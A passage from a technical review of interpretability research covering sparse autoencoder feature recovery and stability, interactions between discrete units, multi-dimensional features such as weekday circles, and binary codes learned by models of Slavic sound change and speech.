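| Plants | 0.4% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 77.6% |
| Random connections | 12.6% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| 8 connections per cause | 1.2% | 23.6% | 71.6% | 92.8% |
| 24 connections per cause | 0.4% | 17.2% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

Models with exactly the right number of units usually failed, and adding extra units helped a great deal. The successful models could still be interpreted because most of the extra units were rarely on, had weak connections or duplicated another unit. After the researchers filtered these out, exactly eight units remained in all but 255 of the 6,929 successful runs.

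The failures are different from the relabelling problem. On the image data, the average test loss was 13.76 with eight units and 12.83 with 32, so the smaller models were often stuck in worse solutions instead of finding equally good alternatives. In one successful run, two units still shared a diamond-shaped cause after ten passes through the data, and one of them learned the whole diamond after another 20 passes.

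Extra units also helped when the model was slightly wrong. The researchers tested this by randomly flipping a tenth of the values in every fourth pixel. Full recovery rose from 0.2% of runs with eight units to 27% with 16. The successful models tended to use one of the spare units for the noise.

Five of the eight image causes had no anchor pixel, so recovery was possible even without the condition that most proofs for noisy-OR networks use. However, in a noisy-OR decoder, turning on a cause can only make an observation more likely, which rules out XOR and determines which state is on. These results therefore provide little evidence about a deep decoder that can undo almost any relabelling.

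Sparse autoencoders have done less well on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-number activations from 3,200 known directions. Each direction was on or off at random, with varying strength, and about 20 were on at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of units and sparsity. When all directions were equally likely to be on, an autoencoder with a top-*k* limit recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none.

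They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four types now explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but the top-*k* version recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Very different codes therefore reconstructed the activations almost equally well. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. Unequal feature frequencies can remove ambiguity in principle, but here the rare features contributed too little to the reconstruction score for training to find them.

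A better encoder does not necessarily solve this. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger artificial data sets with correlated and hierarchical features. On these, one type of autoencoder with a more elaborate encoder reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

### Whether two training runs find the same units

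Real data usually come with no list of true features to check against, but researchers can train the same model twice and compare the units. Agreement is only a minimum requirement, because both runs could learn the same unreadable code. But if the runs find different units, at least one has not found a unique set of true features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random start. Autoencoders with 131,000 units, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their units across runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than those with a top-*k* limit, even at the same sparsity.

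Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 units each on GPT-2 and matched units whose output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. With a top-*k* limit of 64 active units, 52% of units reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. With an L1 penalty and similar sparsity, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of the top-*k* units were still unstable.

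Removing the stable units, meaning those that reappear, damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones, which explanation scores often fail to do. Stable units largely disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights.

Changing an autoencoder's size changes its units less than some earlier work suggested. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained autoencoders of increasing size on two models that represent texts as vectors. About 70% of the units in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 units. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their units.

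Even if two runs learn the same directions, they may use them for different inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some sets of directions, there is always another equally accurate encoder that turns on different units. So they compared which units were on as well as the directions. In two top-*k* runs on a small language model, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the units that were on for an input in either run were on in both.

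The most elaborate encoder tested raised this overlap from 11% to 99.7% on noise-free artificial data, but lowered it slightly, to 37.5%, on the language model. Letting units take negative values raised the language model's overlap to 63%. This helps stability, but such units are even further from simple on-off units.

Training runs can learn different units even when the features are strictly on or off. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding eight directions at equal strength, drawn from a set of 100 in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Units for the first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but units for the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. The runs found similar planes but divided them among their units in different ways.

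## Spread over many units, or carried by their interactions

Gerasimov and colleagues' training runs produced the same plane but divided it among units differently. When several units share a feature, each might add a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others' states, or the units might interact, so that one unit's effect depends on the states of others. Researchers have reported both in models of sound change and speech, as the next section describes.

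If the sharing is additive, a person can in principle still read the units one at a time, by writing down each unit's contribution and adding up the contributions of those that are on. If the units interact, a list of single-unit effects is not enough, because each unit's effect depends on which other units are on.

### Every output as a sum of products

The two kinds of sharing are easy to separate if an off unit counts as −1 and an on unit as +1. Any number *f* that a decoder computes from two units, *x*₁ and *x*₂, then has exactly one expression of this form:

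*f* = *k*₀ + *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + *k*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂

The constant *k*₀ is the average output over all four codes. The next two terms are single-unit effects, and the last is the interaction. With more units there is one term for every set of units, so eight units give 256 terms: a constant, 8 single units, 28 pairs and 219 larger sets. The expression is unique because there are as many coefficients as codes and no product is a weighted sum of the others. Each coefficient is the average, over all codes, of *f* times the corresponding product.

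Switching unit 1 from off to on changes *k*₁*x*₁ by 2*k*₁. It also changes every product that contains *x*₁, but each of those changes is positive in half of the contexts and negative in the other half. If all contexts count equally, these changes cancel, and the mean effect in a flip test is exactly 2*k*₁.

This depends on coding the units as −1 and +1. With 0 and 1, XOR is *u* + *v* − 2*uv*, which has a separate term for each unit, but the coefficient of *u* is its effect only when *v* is off.

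The squared coefficients, excluding *k*₀, add up to the variance of the output over all codes, so one can calculate what share of that variance comes from interactions.

### A product, an average and a vote

Code B stores an object's colour in unit 1 and colour XOR shape in unit 2. If a square counts as +1 and a circle as −1, then

shape = −*x*₁*x*₂

For example, the red circle has both units on, which gives −1. All the variation comes from the interaction and both single-unit coefficients are zero, yet flipping either unit always changes the shape.

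For a yes-no output, the influence of a unit is the share of codes for which flipping that unit changes the output. If the output, like the units, is coded as −1 and +1, the influence equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all products that contain the unit. Each unit of code B has an influence of 1 on shape, although its average effect is zero.

Now suppose a decoder sets the pitch of a sound to the average of five units:

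pitch = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅) / 5

The feature is spread over all five units, but they don't interact, so switching on any one raises the pitch by 0.4 in every context. Each unit alone is a poor detector of pitch, with a correlation of only 0.45, but a person who knew how much each one contributes could predict the pitch perfectly from which units are on.

Next, suppose the decoder outputs only whether the pitch is high or low, depending on whether most of the five units are on. Flipping one unit now changes the output only when the other four are split two against two. This happens in 6 of 16 cases, so the unit's influence is 0.375. The single-unit terms account for 70% of the variation and interactions for the other 30%. The interactions come from turning a graded score into a yes-no decision, not from any change in the underlying pitch.

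| Output | Variation from single units | Variation from interactions | Influence of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in code B | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Average of five units | 100% | 0% | Not a yes-no output |
| Majority vote of five units | 70% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Whether two units are both on | 67% | 33% | 0.5 |

The last row shows that an interaction can be harmless. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of bird attributes such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which might share a "yellow" unit and combine it with others. Detecting a yellow head would then require two units to be on together. A search for one unit per attribute would fail, even though "yellow" and "head" would be good labels for the two units.

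These percentages are calculated as if all codes were equally common. When they are not, interactions can contribute to the average effects. In the earlier example where nine objects in ten were blue, unit 2 of code B had a mean effect of +0.8 on squareness, which came entirely from the interaction.

### Searching for interactions

With 128 units there are 8,128 pairs, 341,376 sets of three, and far too many larger sets to examine one by one. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) record whether each neuron in a layer is active and treat the rest of the network as a function from those on-off patterns to an output. To avoid examining every set, they look only for the function's large coefficients.

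The search adapts the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It works because the squared coefficients have a fixed total, and random samples are enough to estimate how much of that total belongs to a whole family of sets, such as all those that contain neuron 1 but not neuron 2. If a family's share is too small, the algorithm discards it without checking its sets individually. Otherwise, it splits the family in two and continues with each half.

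A trained network produces only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so Reing and colleagues set the output to zero for all the others. This avoids relying on codes that the network never uses, but it makes correlated units look like interactions. They illustrate the problem with five units and four observed patterns:

| Units 1 and 2 | Units 3 and 4 | Unit 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | Both on | On | +1 |
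| Only unit 1 on | Both off | On | −1 |
| Only unit 2 on | Both off | On | −1 |
| Both off | Both on | On | +1 |

The output always equals *x*₃, *x*₄, *x*₁*x*₂, and the product of all five, so these terms all get equally large coefficients. To avoid false interactions, the method rejects a unit if combinations of the units already in the set make it redundant.

That filter sensibly favours simple explanations, but the four patterns cannot show whether the network actually uses *x*₃ or the product *x*₁*x*₂. To find out, someone would have to flip *x*₁ alone and see whether the output changed. Guo and colleagues' proof, described earlier, establishes the same limit for activations in general.

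Activation Spectroscopy did well in tests where the correct answer was known. In one, the output was a logical rule of four inputs, and single-input terms accounted for only about 6% of its variation. The method recovered the inputs' relative influence exactly. When Reing and colleagues added a fifth input that never changed, Activation Spectroscopy gave it no weight, while other common methods for measuring importance all gave it some and often ranked it most important.

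They then trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. With more dropout, the important sets contained fewer neurons, and more of the remaining neurons were redundant with them. This makes sense, because losing random neurons is more likely to disrupt a large combination than a small one, and spare copies limit the damage. The result suggests that training can make a code less distributed. However, smaller sets are not necessarily easier to name, and Reing and colleagues did not try to label these neurons.

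### A weak test in a language model

The researchers also applied the method to a RoBERTa language model that others had fine-tuned to recognise emotions in text. They searched one layer and found important sets of up to four neurons. They then tested 6,400 sentences, setting each chosen neuron to zero if it was active and to its average value if it was not.

Changing at least one of the sets altered the model's decision in 32.4% of cases. This shows that the neurons affect the decision, but the result would be just as likely if their effects simply added up. In 0.96% of cases, changing a single neuron and changing its group led to different decisions. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the neurons' joint state matters.

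The 0.96% figure is very weak evidence of interaction. In their main example, a comment about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 altered the decision. Changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not, because the other two counteracted it. Purely additive effects can do the same. Suppose the model calls a sentence positive if its score is above zero, and the sentence scores 2. Changing neuron 700 subtracts 3, and changing either of the others adds 1.5:

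| Neurons changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Positive |
| 700 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Negative |
| 436, 700 and 744 | 2 − 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2 | Positive |

The low figure doesn't show that the neurons' effects are additive either. Many interventions left the decision unchanged, so changing neurons singly and changing them as a group could often give the same result however their effects combine.

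A better test looks at the score before the model turns it into a decision. For two units, with everything else fixed, the interaction is

*f*(both on) − *f*(only the first on) − *f*(only the second on) + *f*(both off)

This is zero if the effects are additive. For squareness in code B, counting a square as 1 and a circle as 0, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

### How much interaction there is in sparse autoencoders

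Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this on a larger scale. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active units of a sparse autoencoder and removed the contributions of different subsets of them from a language model's activations, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. They then ran the rest of the model and computed a score, such as how much the model preferred the correct form of a verb to the wrong one.

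Sixteen units have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt. They used 256 to estimate the single-unit effects and the other 128 to test how well the sum of those effects predicted the score. They did this in three models for six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, copying a name and recalling a fact.

In the main layers studied, single-unit effects explained all but about 1.5–8% of the variation. Adding interactions between pairs of units usually explained most of the rest. So in these tests, a unit's effect barely depended on which of the other 15 units were present.

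The choice of units also mattered. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that covered the same directions and had the same total, the unexplained share rose in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it rose from 2.2% to 12.0%. The autoencoder's training doesn't directly reward additive effects on behaviour, so this result favours its units.

Interactions were more common when the intervention came earlier in a model. In the earliest layers tested, single-unit effects left 11–32% of the variation unexplained. Random mixtures showed much the same trend, so it is probably due in part to the additional processing that follows an early intervention. For name copying in Llama 3.1 8B, however, the unexplained share rose from 20% in the earliest layer to 26% in the latest.

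Steering gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions, each for a different layer of the Llama model, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Adding up the individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. Testing the directions one at a time would therefore have been a poor guide to which combination worked best.

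The 64% is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. Accuracy counts yes-no outcomes, which can create interactions, as the majority vote did. The steering directions also act in sequence, so later ones act on activations that earlier ones have changed.

The small figures are also limited because each comes from one prompt at a time, with 16 units that were already active. A unit could combine additively with its neighbours in every prompt and still have different effects in different prompts. Halving the size of the removals also made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings, as one would expect of any smooth function, but flipping a strictly on-off unit is always a full-sized change.

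### Symbols that depend on earlier symbols

The clearest example of a symbol changing meaning in a trained discrete code comes from Kaiser and Bengio. When they copied a symbol within a code, the copy produced a phrase about either prices or suites, depending on an earlier symbol. The original code already contained the copied symbol once, but the output was a sentence about agricultural policy that mentioned neither prices nor suites.

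Their local encoder, which sees only eight characters per symbol, gave more consistent results. Besides the "gallery" symbol, they found one that produced "climate" and another that produced "itself". Each word fills the eight characters, counting a space and, after "itself", a comma. A less regular symbol produced "countless threat" and then "gas threat", as if it meant "threat" plus a word chosen from the context.

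These few examples show interactions between whole symbols, but they don't show where the interactions arise. The local encoder limits what goes into a symbol, but it doesn't limit how the decoder uses that symbol. The decoder writes text one character at a time and takes into account what it has already written, so changing the first symbol can alter the rest of the sentence even if the later symbols were encoded independently.

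### The days of the week

Some features seem to need a group of units even when the decoder only adds the units' contributions together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another circle.

They define a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently. Breeds of dog would fail too, if each had its own direction and only one occurred at a time. A circle passes because the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on it constrain each other.

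To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder units whose output directions were similar, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this produced 1,000 groups, of which those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of how hard they were to split. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they were unsure whether few exist or their method missed them.

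Moving an activation around the circle changed two larger models' answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is", so the models use information that the circle carries. In early layers, changing only the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the layer's whole activation at the same word.

A model that represents months in a circle doesn't necessarily calculate by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant internal state from the sum "6 + 8" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

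Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of this addition. They form clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum in cycles of a certain length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A cycle of 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and a cycle of 10 gives the last digit. No single cycle identifies 14, but together they narrow it down. The answer is spread over several clusters, although what each one tracks is easy to describe.

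In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how sparse autoencoders divide up such shapes. The units mostly responded to small, overlapping regions, although in principle a few units could cover the whole circle, with their strengths giving the position. For weekdays, individual units favoured particular days. For years, some units came on for years ending in a particular digit, and others marked the decade.

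Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group carries the geometric meaning, and that changing one unit can push an activation off the curve. But a unit for Wednesday is still interpretable, even though it doesn't indicate that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday. Similarly, a unit for the 1980s and a unit for years ending in 7 would together identify 1987, and a person could label both.

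Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give further reason to think that separate units may suit weekdays. When they gradually moved an early activation around the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The circle therefore behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous range.

The gaps between days also had no obvious meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large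 change in another direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Weekdays are an easy case for on-off units because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues point out that features that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

### Units that come on together

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find groups of units without knowing the features in advance. They reduced each unit to −1 or +1 and fitted a model of which units tend to be active together:

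log-probability of a code = constant + Σ *h*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

The *h* terms account for how often each unit is on. After allowing for all the other units, *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if units *i* and *j* tend to come on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. *J*ᵢⱼ may be strongly negative for units that represent neighbouring parts of a curve, because an input usually falls in only one part.

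In tests on colours, days and temperatures, this method identified the groups much better than grouping units by the similarity of their output directions, as Engels and colleagues had done. It also found a group related to measurement error in scientific writing. Still, Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as unreliable, because many units respond to a mixture of things.

The formula has the same products as the expansion of a decoder's output, but *J* shows which units come on together, not what effects they have. For example, seven weekday units might almost never come on together and still have completely additive effects.

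Dependence can also arise in the encoder. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should switch on new units without switching off the old ones. Sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data could behave this way if wide enough. The researchers then added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and recorded which units were active on the noun in a real language model. The active units changed far more than the small change in meaning would suggest.

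If a unit is on for "shovel" but off for "yellow shovel", it has poor recall for shovels, even if the decoder is perfectly additive. The cause may be the language model rather than the autoencoder, because the model might represent the noun differently after an adjective. Autoencoders with a top-*k* limit cannot pass the test, because a new unit can come on only if an old one goes off.

### Decoders with built-in interactions

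A standard sparse autoencoder has an additive decoder, so it can represent a compound such as "Starbucks" either with a separate unit or by adding together its "star" and "coffee" units. The sum cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both stars and coffee.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for products of two or three units. With two units, the reconstruction has the form

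*z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₁*z*₂**d**₁₂

where *z* is a unit's strength and **d** is a direction. The third direction comes in only when both units are active. Storing a separate direction for every pair would take too much memory, so all pairs draw on a small set of shared directions.

The researchers trained 12 matched pairs of autoencoders on four language models, with the product terms included in only one autoencoder of each pair. They picked the best single unit for each of a range of classification tasks. The average F1 score was higher with the product terms in all 12 comparisons, by about 8 percentage points overall. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, so each unit can represent a more consistent meaning.

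The product terms make it easier to say when a unit comes on but harder to say what it does, because its effect on the reconstruction now depends on which other units are active. A code could therefore score better on selectivity and worse in flip tests.

It is less clear that the interactions are a real part of how the language models store information. With them added, reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three. An ordinary autoencoder with 16,384 units may have enough room to give common compounds their own units.

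The strength of an interaction barely correlated with how often its two units occurred together (0.06), so the product terms do not merely record common pairs. A language model scored 70,000 of the pairs on how well they matched a meaningful combination, and only 12% scored above 0.9.

The steering experiment provides limited support for the role of interactions. For 27 compounds, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 with the two relevant units and checked whether the intended word became more likely. Their autoencoder beat the ordinary one for 21 of the compounds. For instance, steering with "Canada" and "oil" produced the name of the Keystone XL pipeline. But they added only **d**₁ + **d**₂ and left out the product direction, so the result suggests that the individual directions improved, not that the interaction term made the compound appear.

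### Whether the single unit is the right thing to test

Many researchers would object that single units are the wrong thing to test. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Bolik and colleagues describe as a central conjecture in this field, a network stores each feature as a direction in its activation space. If so, a network can represent a feature consistently even when no single unit matches it.

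This answer works well for additive spread. In the five-unit pitch example, the feature is a direction that weights every unit equally. A weighted sum of the units recovers it exactly, so it doesn't matter that each unit correlates only weakly with pitch. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea, as they are trained to find useful directions and give each one its own unit.

No direction can recover shape in code B, because reading along a direction means taking a weighted sum of the units, and the weighted sum that best fits shape gives both units a weight of zero. Engels and colleagues' circles raise a milder problem, because describing a position on a circle takes at least two directions. Engels and colleagues ask whether single autoencoder units are the right objects for explaining a model's computation if some features have several dimensions.

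Directions are also less convenient in a strictly on-off code. A researcher can add a small amount of a direction to continuous activations, but an on-off unit cannot move a tenth of the way from 0 to 1. Changing the pitch from its lowest to its highest value means flipping all five units, each of which may also contribute to other features. The direction would still explain how the code stores pitch, but it would not give researchers a single switch for pitch, which was the appeal of on-off units.

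## Binary codes for sound change and speech sounds

Speech is a fair test for on-off units because linguists already describe speech sounds with on-off features. For example, *b* is voiced, made with the lips and not nasal. Switching off voicing gives *p*, and switching on nasality gives, roughly, *m*. Researchers studying a speech model therefore start with a list of features to look for, which they don't have for a general language model. A network might still divide up sounds differently from linguists, so a missing voicing unit wouldn't prove that the units are meaningless.

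### Slavic sound change

Related languages differ partly because of regular sound changes. The Proto-Slavic word for "city" was roughly *gordŭ*. Russian added a vowel after the *r*, giving *gorod*, a change called pleophony. Croatian and Czech swapped the vowel and the *r*, giving *grad* and *hrad*, a change called metathesis. Ukrainian *horod* has pleophony like Russian but an initial *h* like Czech. In an ideal binary code, one unit would stand for pleophony and another for the *h*, and each language's code would show which changes the language had undergone.

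Cathcart and Wandl hoped to find such units in their Slavic network. They took 11,400 word forms from an etymological dictionary, from 1,572 in Russian down to 79 in Belarusian. The network reads a Proto-Slavic word sound by sound and writes its descendant in one of 13 languages. All the languages share the same weights. Only a code of 128 on-off units, attached to every input sound, tells the network which language to produce. The researchers trained this code with a straight-through estimator and compared it with two continuous codes of the same length:

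| Language code | Words wrong | Sounds wrong | Distance from accepted family tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | 53.0% | 14.0% | 0.368 |
| Continuous, any value | 53.5% | 14.3% | 0.322 |
| Continuous, between 0 and 1 | 55.9% | 15.1% | 0.247 |

The error rates are for words held out of training. The on-off code did best, but it beat the unrestricted code by only about 57 words in 11,400. The two networks shared roughly 80% of their errors and therefore disagreed on more than 2,000 words, so a gap of 57 could easily be chance. Still, forcing the units to be on or off evidently did not reduce accuracy.

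For the last column, Cathcart and Wandl built a family tree from each set of codes and counted how many groups of four languages it arranged differently from the accepted tree. The on-off codes gave the worst match. Cathcart and Wandl suggest that the network may have picked up features that spread between neighbouring languages. A simpler possibility is that the codes only have to differ from one another, so related languages need not get similar ones.

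### Switching on single units

Each language had between 32 and 61 units on, and only one of the 128 units was off for all 13 languages. When Cathcart and Wandl turned on individual units and gave the network a Proto-Slavic word, the results were neither interpretable nor coherent. Processes such as metathesis and pleophony seemed to be spread over several units. They inferred that interactions between units, rather than single units, influence the decoder.

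That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Cathcart and Wandl call these attempts preliminary, and they don't say what state the other units were in. If the other 127 were off, the network received a code quite unlike its training codes, all of which had at least 32 units on. They also didn't measure any interaction between units, although testing every pair for one word and one starting code would take only 8,257 runs, which is feasible for a network of this size.

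Units whose effects only add up could look just as incoherent when switched on alone. In this network, the first layer gives each unit a fixed set of weights and adds up the weights of the units that are on, so any interaction has to arise later. Suppose language A switches on units 1 and 2, and the next layer must receive a total of 7 from them. The two units could contribute 3 and 4, or 103 and −96. Language A comes out the same either way, but switching on unit 1 alone sends the next layer 3 in one network and 103 in the other. A person who saw gibberish in the second case might attribute it to an interaction between the units, even though their contributions are only added together.

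The Slavic data leave the same ambiguity on a larger scale, because the network trained on only 13 codes. Two random codes with 46 units on would differ in about 59 places, so comparing two languages is unlikely to isolate one unit. Some features also occur in the same set of languages. Pleophony occurs only in the East Slavic languages, here Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian. A unit that was on for exactly those three could stand for pleophony or for anything else that sets them apart.

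The training did not reward sparsity, so there was no penalty for turning on extra units. Lack of room cannot explain why so many were on, since telling 13 languages apart takes fewer than four bits. One unit was off for every language, which is about what chance would produce. If each of the 128 units had a 36% chance of being on for each language, an average of 0.4 units would be off for all of them.

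Cathcart and Wandl tried to make the code sparser with the Indian buffet prior that Singh and colleagues had used. This made the code too sparse, because the prior's falling probabilities meant that units rarely came on. Changing the weight of the penalty did not help. They mention dropout as a simpler method they had not yet tried.

### One flip away from Russian

A second experiment started from the codes of real languages and flipped one unit at a time. The resulting words were mostly pronounceable, and many flips gave the same word. For the Polish word for "soap", the 128 flips produced only thirteen different forms.

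Russian *moloko*, "milk", comes from Proto-Slavic *melko*. Its neighbours were either the Russian form itself or forms like *mleko*, in which the *l* had moved and the vowels had changed as well, so Cathcart and Wandl conclude that the network had learned the two changes jointly. Two neighbours of the Polish word for "milk", however, roughly *milko* and *mliko*, differ in the order of the *l* and the vowel but not in the vowel's quality. Cathcart and Wandl add that joint learning may not be a mistake, since Slavic linguists generally think that pleophony and metathesis had a common early origin and then developed differently in each dialect.

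Some single flips produced a recognisable change, though it combined two changes that a linguist would list separately. Cathcart and Wandl report neighbours only for individual words, so they don't show whether the flip that turns *moloko* into *mleko* also turns *gorod* into something like *grad*. A unit for metathesis would have to make such changes throughout the vocabulary.

Further trials used 100 random codes at each of four densities, with 20% to 80% of the units on. The average Proto-Slavic word had 20 to 24 different outcomes per 100 codes. The words still looked well formed, so the network can handle many unfamiliar codes. "Incoherent" in the single-unit trials may therefore mean that the changes followed no pattern, not that the words were garbled.

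However, a random code can produce plausible words through sound changes too irregular for a plausible language. The researchers invented sets of Proto-Slavic words that differed only in their first consonant, such as *pirti*, *tirti*, *birti* and *dirti*, and gave them to the network with random codes. One typical set came out as roughly *prtc*, *trt*, *brts* and *drt*. The endings differ, although in real languages the first consonant of a word rarely determines how the end develops.

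### Eight bits for single sounds

Shain and Elsner's eight-bit codes describe individual speech sounds instead of whole languages. Their network learned from about two and a half hours of Xitsonga and five hours of English, so the data constrain each bit much more tightly than 13 languages can.

They first treated all sounds with the same eight-bit pattern as a group and compared the groups with linguists' sound categories. Homogeneity is high if each group contains mostly one category, completeness is high if each category falls mostly into one group, and the V-measure combines them. All three run from 0 to 1:

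| Language and code | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xitsonga, trained | 0.462 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| Xitsonga, random groups | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| English, trained | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.216 |
| English, random groups | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The trained codes did much better than random grouping but were far from the linguists' categories. Completeness was lower than homogeneity, which means that the network often spread one category over several patterns. The Xitsonga speakers were reading aloud and the English speakers were having conversations, which may explain some of the difference in results between the languages.

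Shain and Elsner then trained a classifier made of 100 decision trees to predict each linguistic feature from the eight bits. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Feature | Xitsonga | English |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Sonorant (vowels, nasals and similar sounds) | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Syllabic (mainly vowels) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Strident (hissing sounds such as *s*) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Nasal | 0.51 | 0.41 |
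| Lateral (*l*-like sounds) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Labiodental (such as *f*) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Spread glottis (such as *h*) | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The order is similar in two unrelated languages. Shain and Elsner point out that infants also detect voicing early and have more trouble with some distinctions among nasals and among hissing sounds.

The F1 scores exaggerate the differences, though, because F1 depends on how common a feature is. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the sounds that have a feature and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Its F1 is 0.80 if half of all sounds have the feature but only 0.14 if 2% do. The low scores for rare features such as labiodental may therefore be weak evidence about the code. High scores can also be misleading. If 70% of sounds were voiced, labelling every sound "voiced" would give an F1 of 0.82.

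Nasals are a clearer case of a feature without a clean code. In Xitsonga, the classifier found 88% of them, but only 36% of the sounds it labeled nasal were nasal. Shain and Elsner explain that the nasals' patterns are similar to each other but also to those of other sounds. Voiced sounds, by contrast, form no visible cluster, but the classifier can identify them reliably.

None of this shows what a single bit stands for. With only 256 possible patterns, a flexible classifier can work almost like a lookup table that stores the most likely answer for each pattern. It would give code B from the coloured-shapes example a perfect score for shape. Accepting any function of the bits makes sense in a study of what infants could learn from sound. To find out whether one bit tracks voicing, Shain and Elsner could have scored each of the eight bits against each of the 26 Xitsonga features, but they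 don't report those scores.

Elsner later returned to the subject with Chen. Their 2023 paper, *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, describes the features in autoencoders like this one as distributed across the code, so that finding them requires classifiers. The 2019 experiment only weakly supports that description, because it used classifiers without testing whether a single bit was enough to identify a feature.

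### Three bits for eight words

In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2020) tested a design that trains a network to produce sounds from which its code can be recovered. FiwGAN has three networks. A generator turns a code into about a second of sound. A discriminator learns to distinguish these sounds from real recordings, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. The third network receives only the generated sound and learns to recover the code. Its errors also change the generator, which therefore learns to give different codes recognisably different sounds.

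In one experiment, the code had three on-off bits, with 97 random continuous values to supply variation. The training data were 5,165 unlabelled recordings of eight English words: *ask*, *carry*, *dark*, *greasy*, *like*, *suit*, *water* and *year*. Three bits give eight codes, enough for one per word. To test the result, Beguš set the active bits to 2 instead of 1, which exaggerates their effect, and a phonetician transcribed 100 outputs per code. Six words had a code of their own, which produced the right word 46–61% of the time. When the active bits were set to 15, six of the codes gave a single word in 87–100% of outputs, but 15 is far outside the on-off range of 0 to 1.

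Beguš then used regressions to test how well the bits predicted the word, measuring fit by AIC, which penalises complicated models and is lower for better ones. With all three bits as separate predictors, the AIC was 2135.5. Leaving out the first, second or third bit raised it to 2527.2, 2413.0 or 2773.3 respectively. Each bit therefore helps to identify the word, but that would be true of almost any way of numbering eight words in binary.

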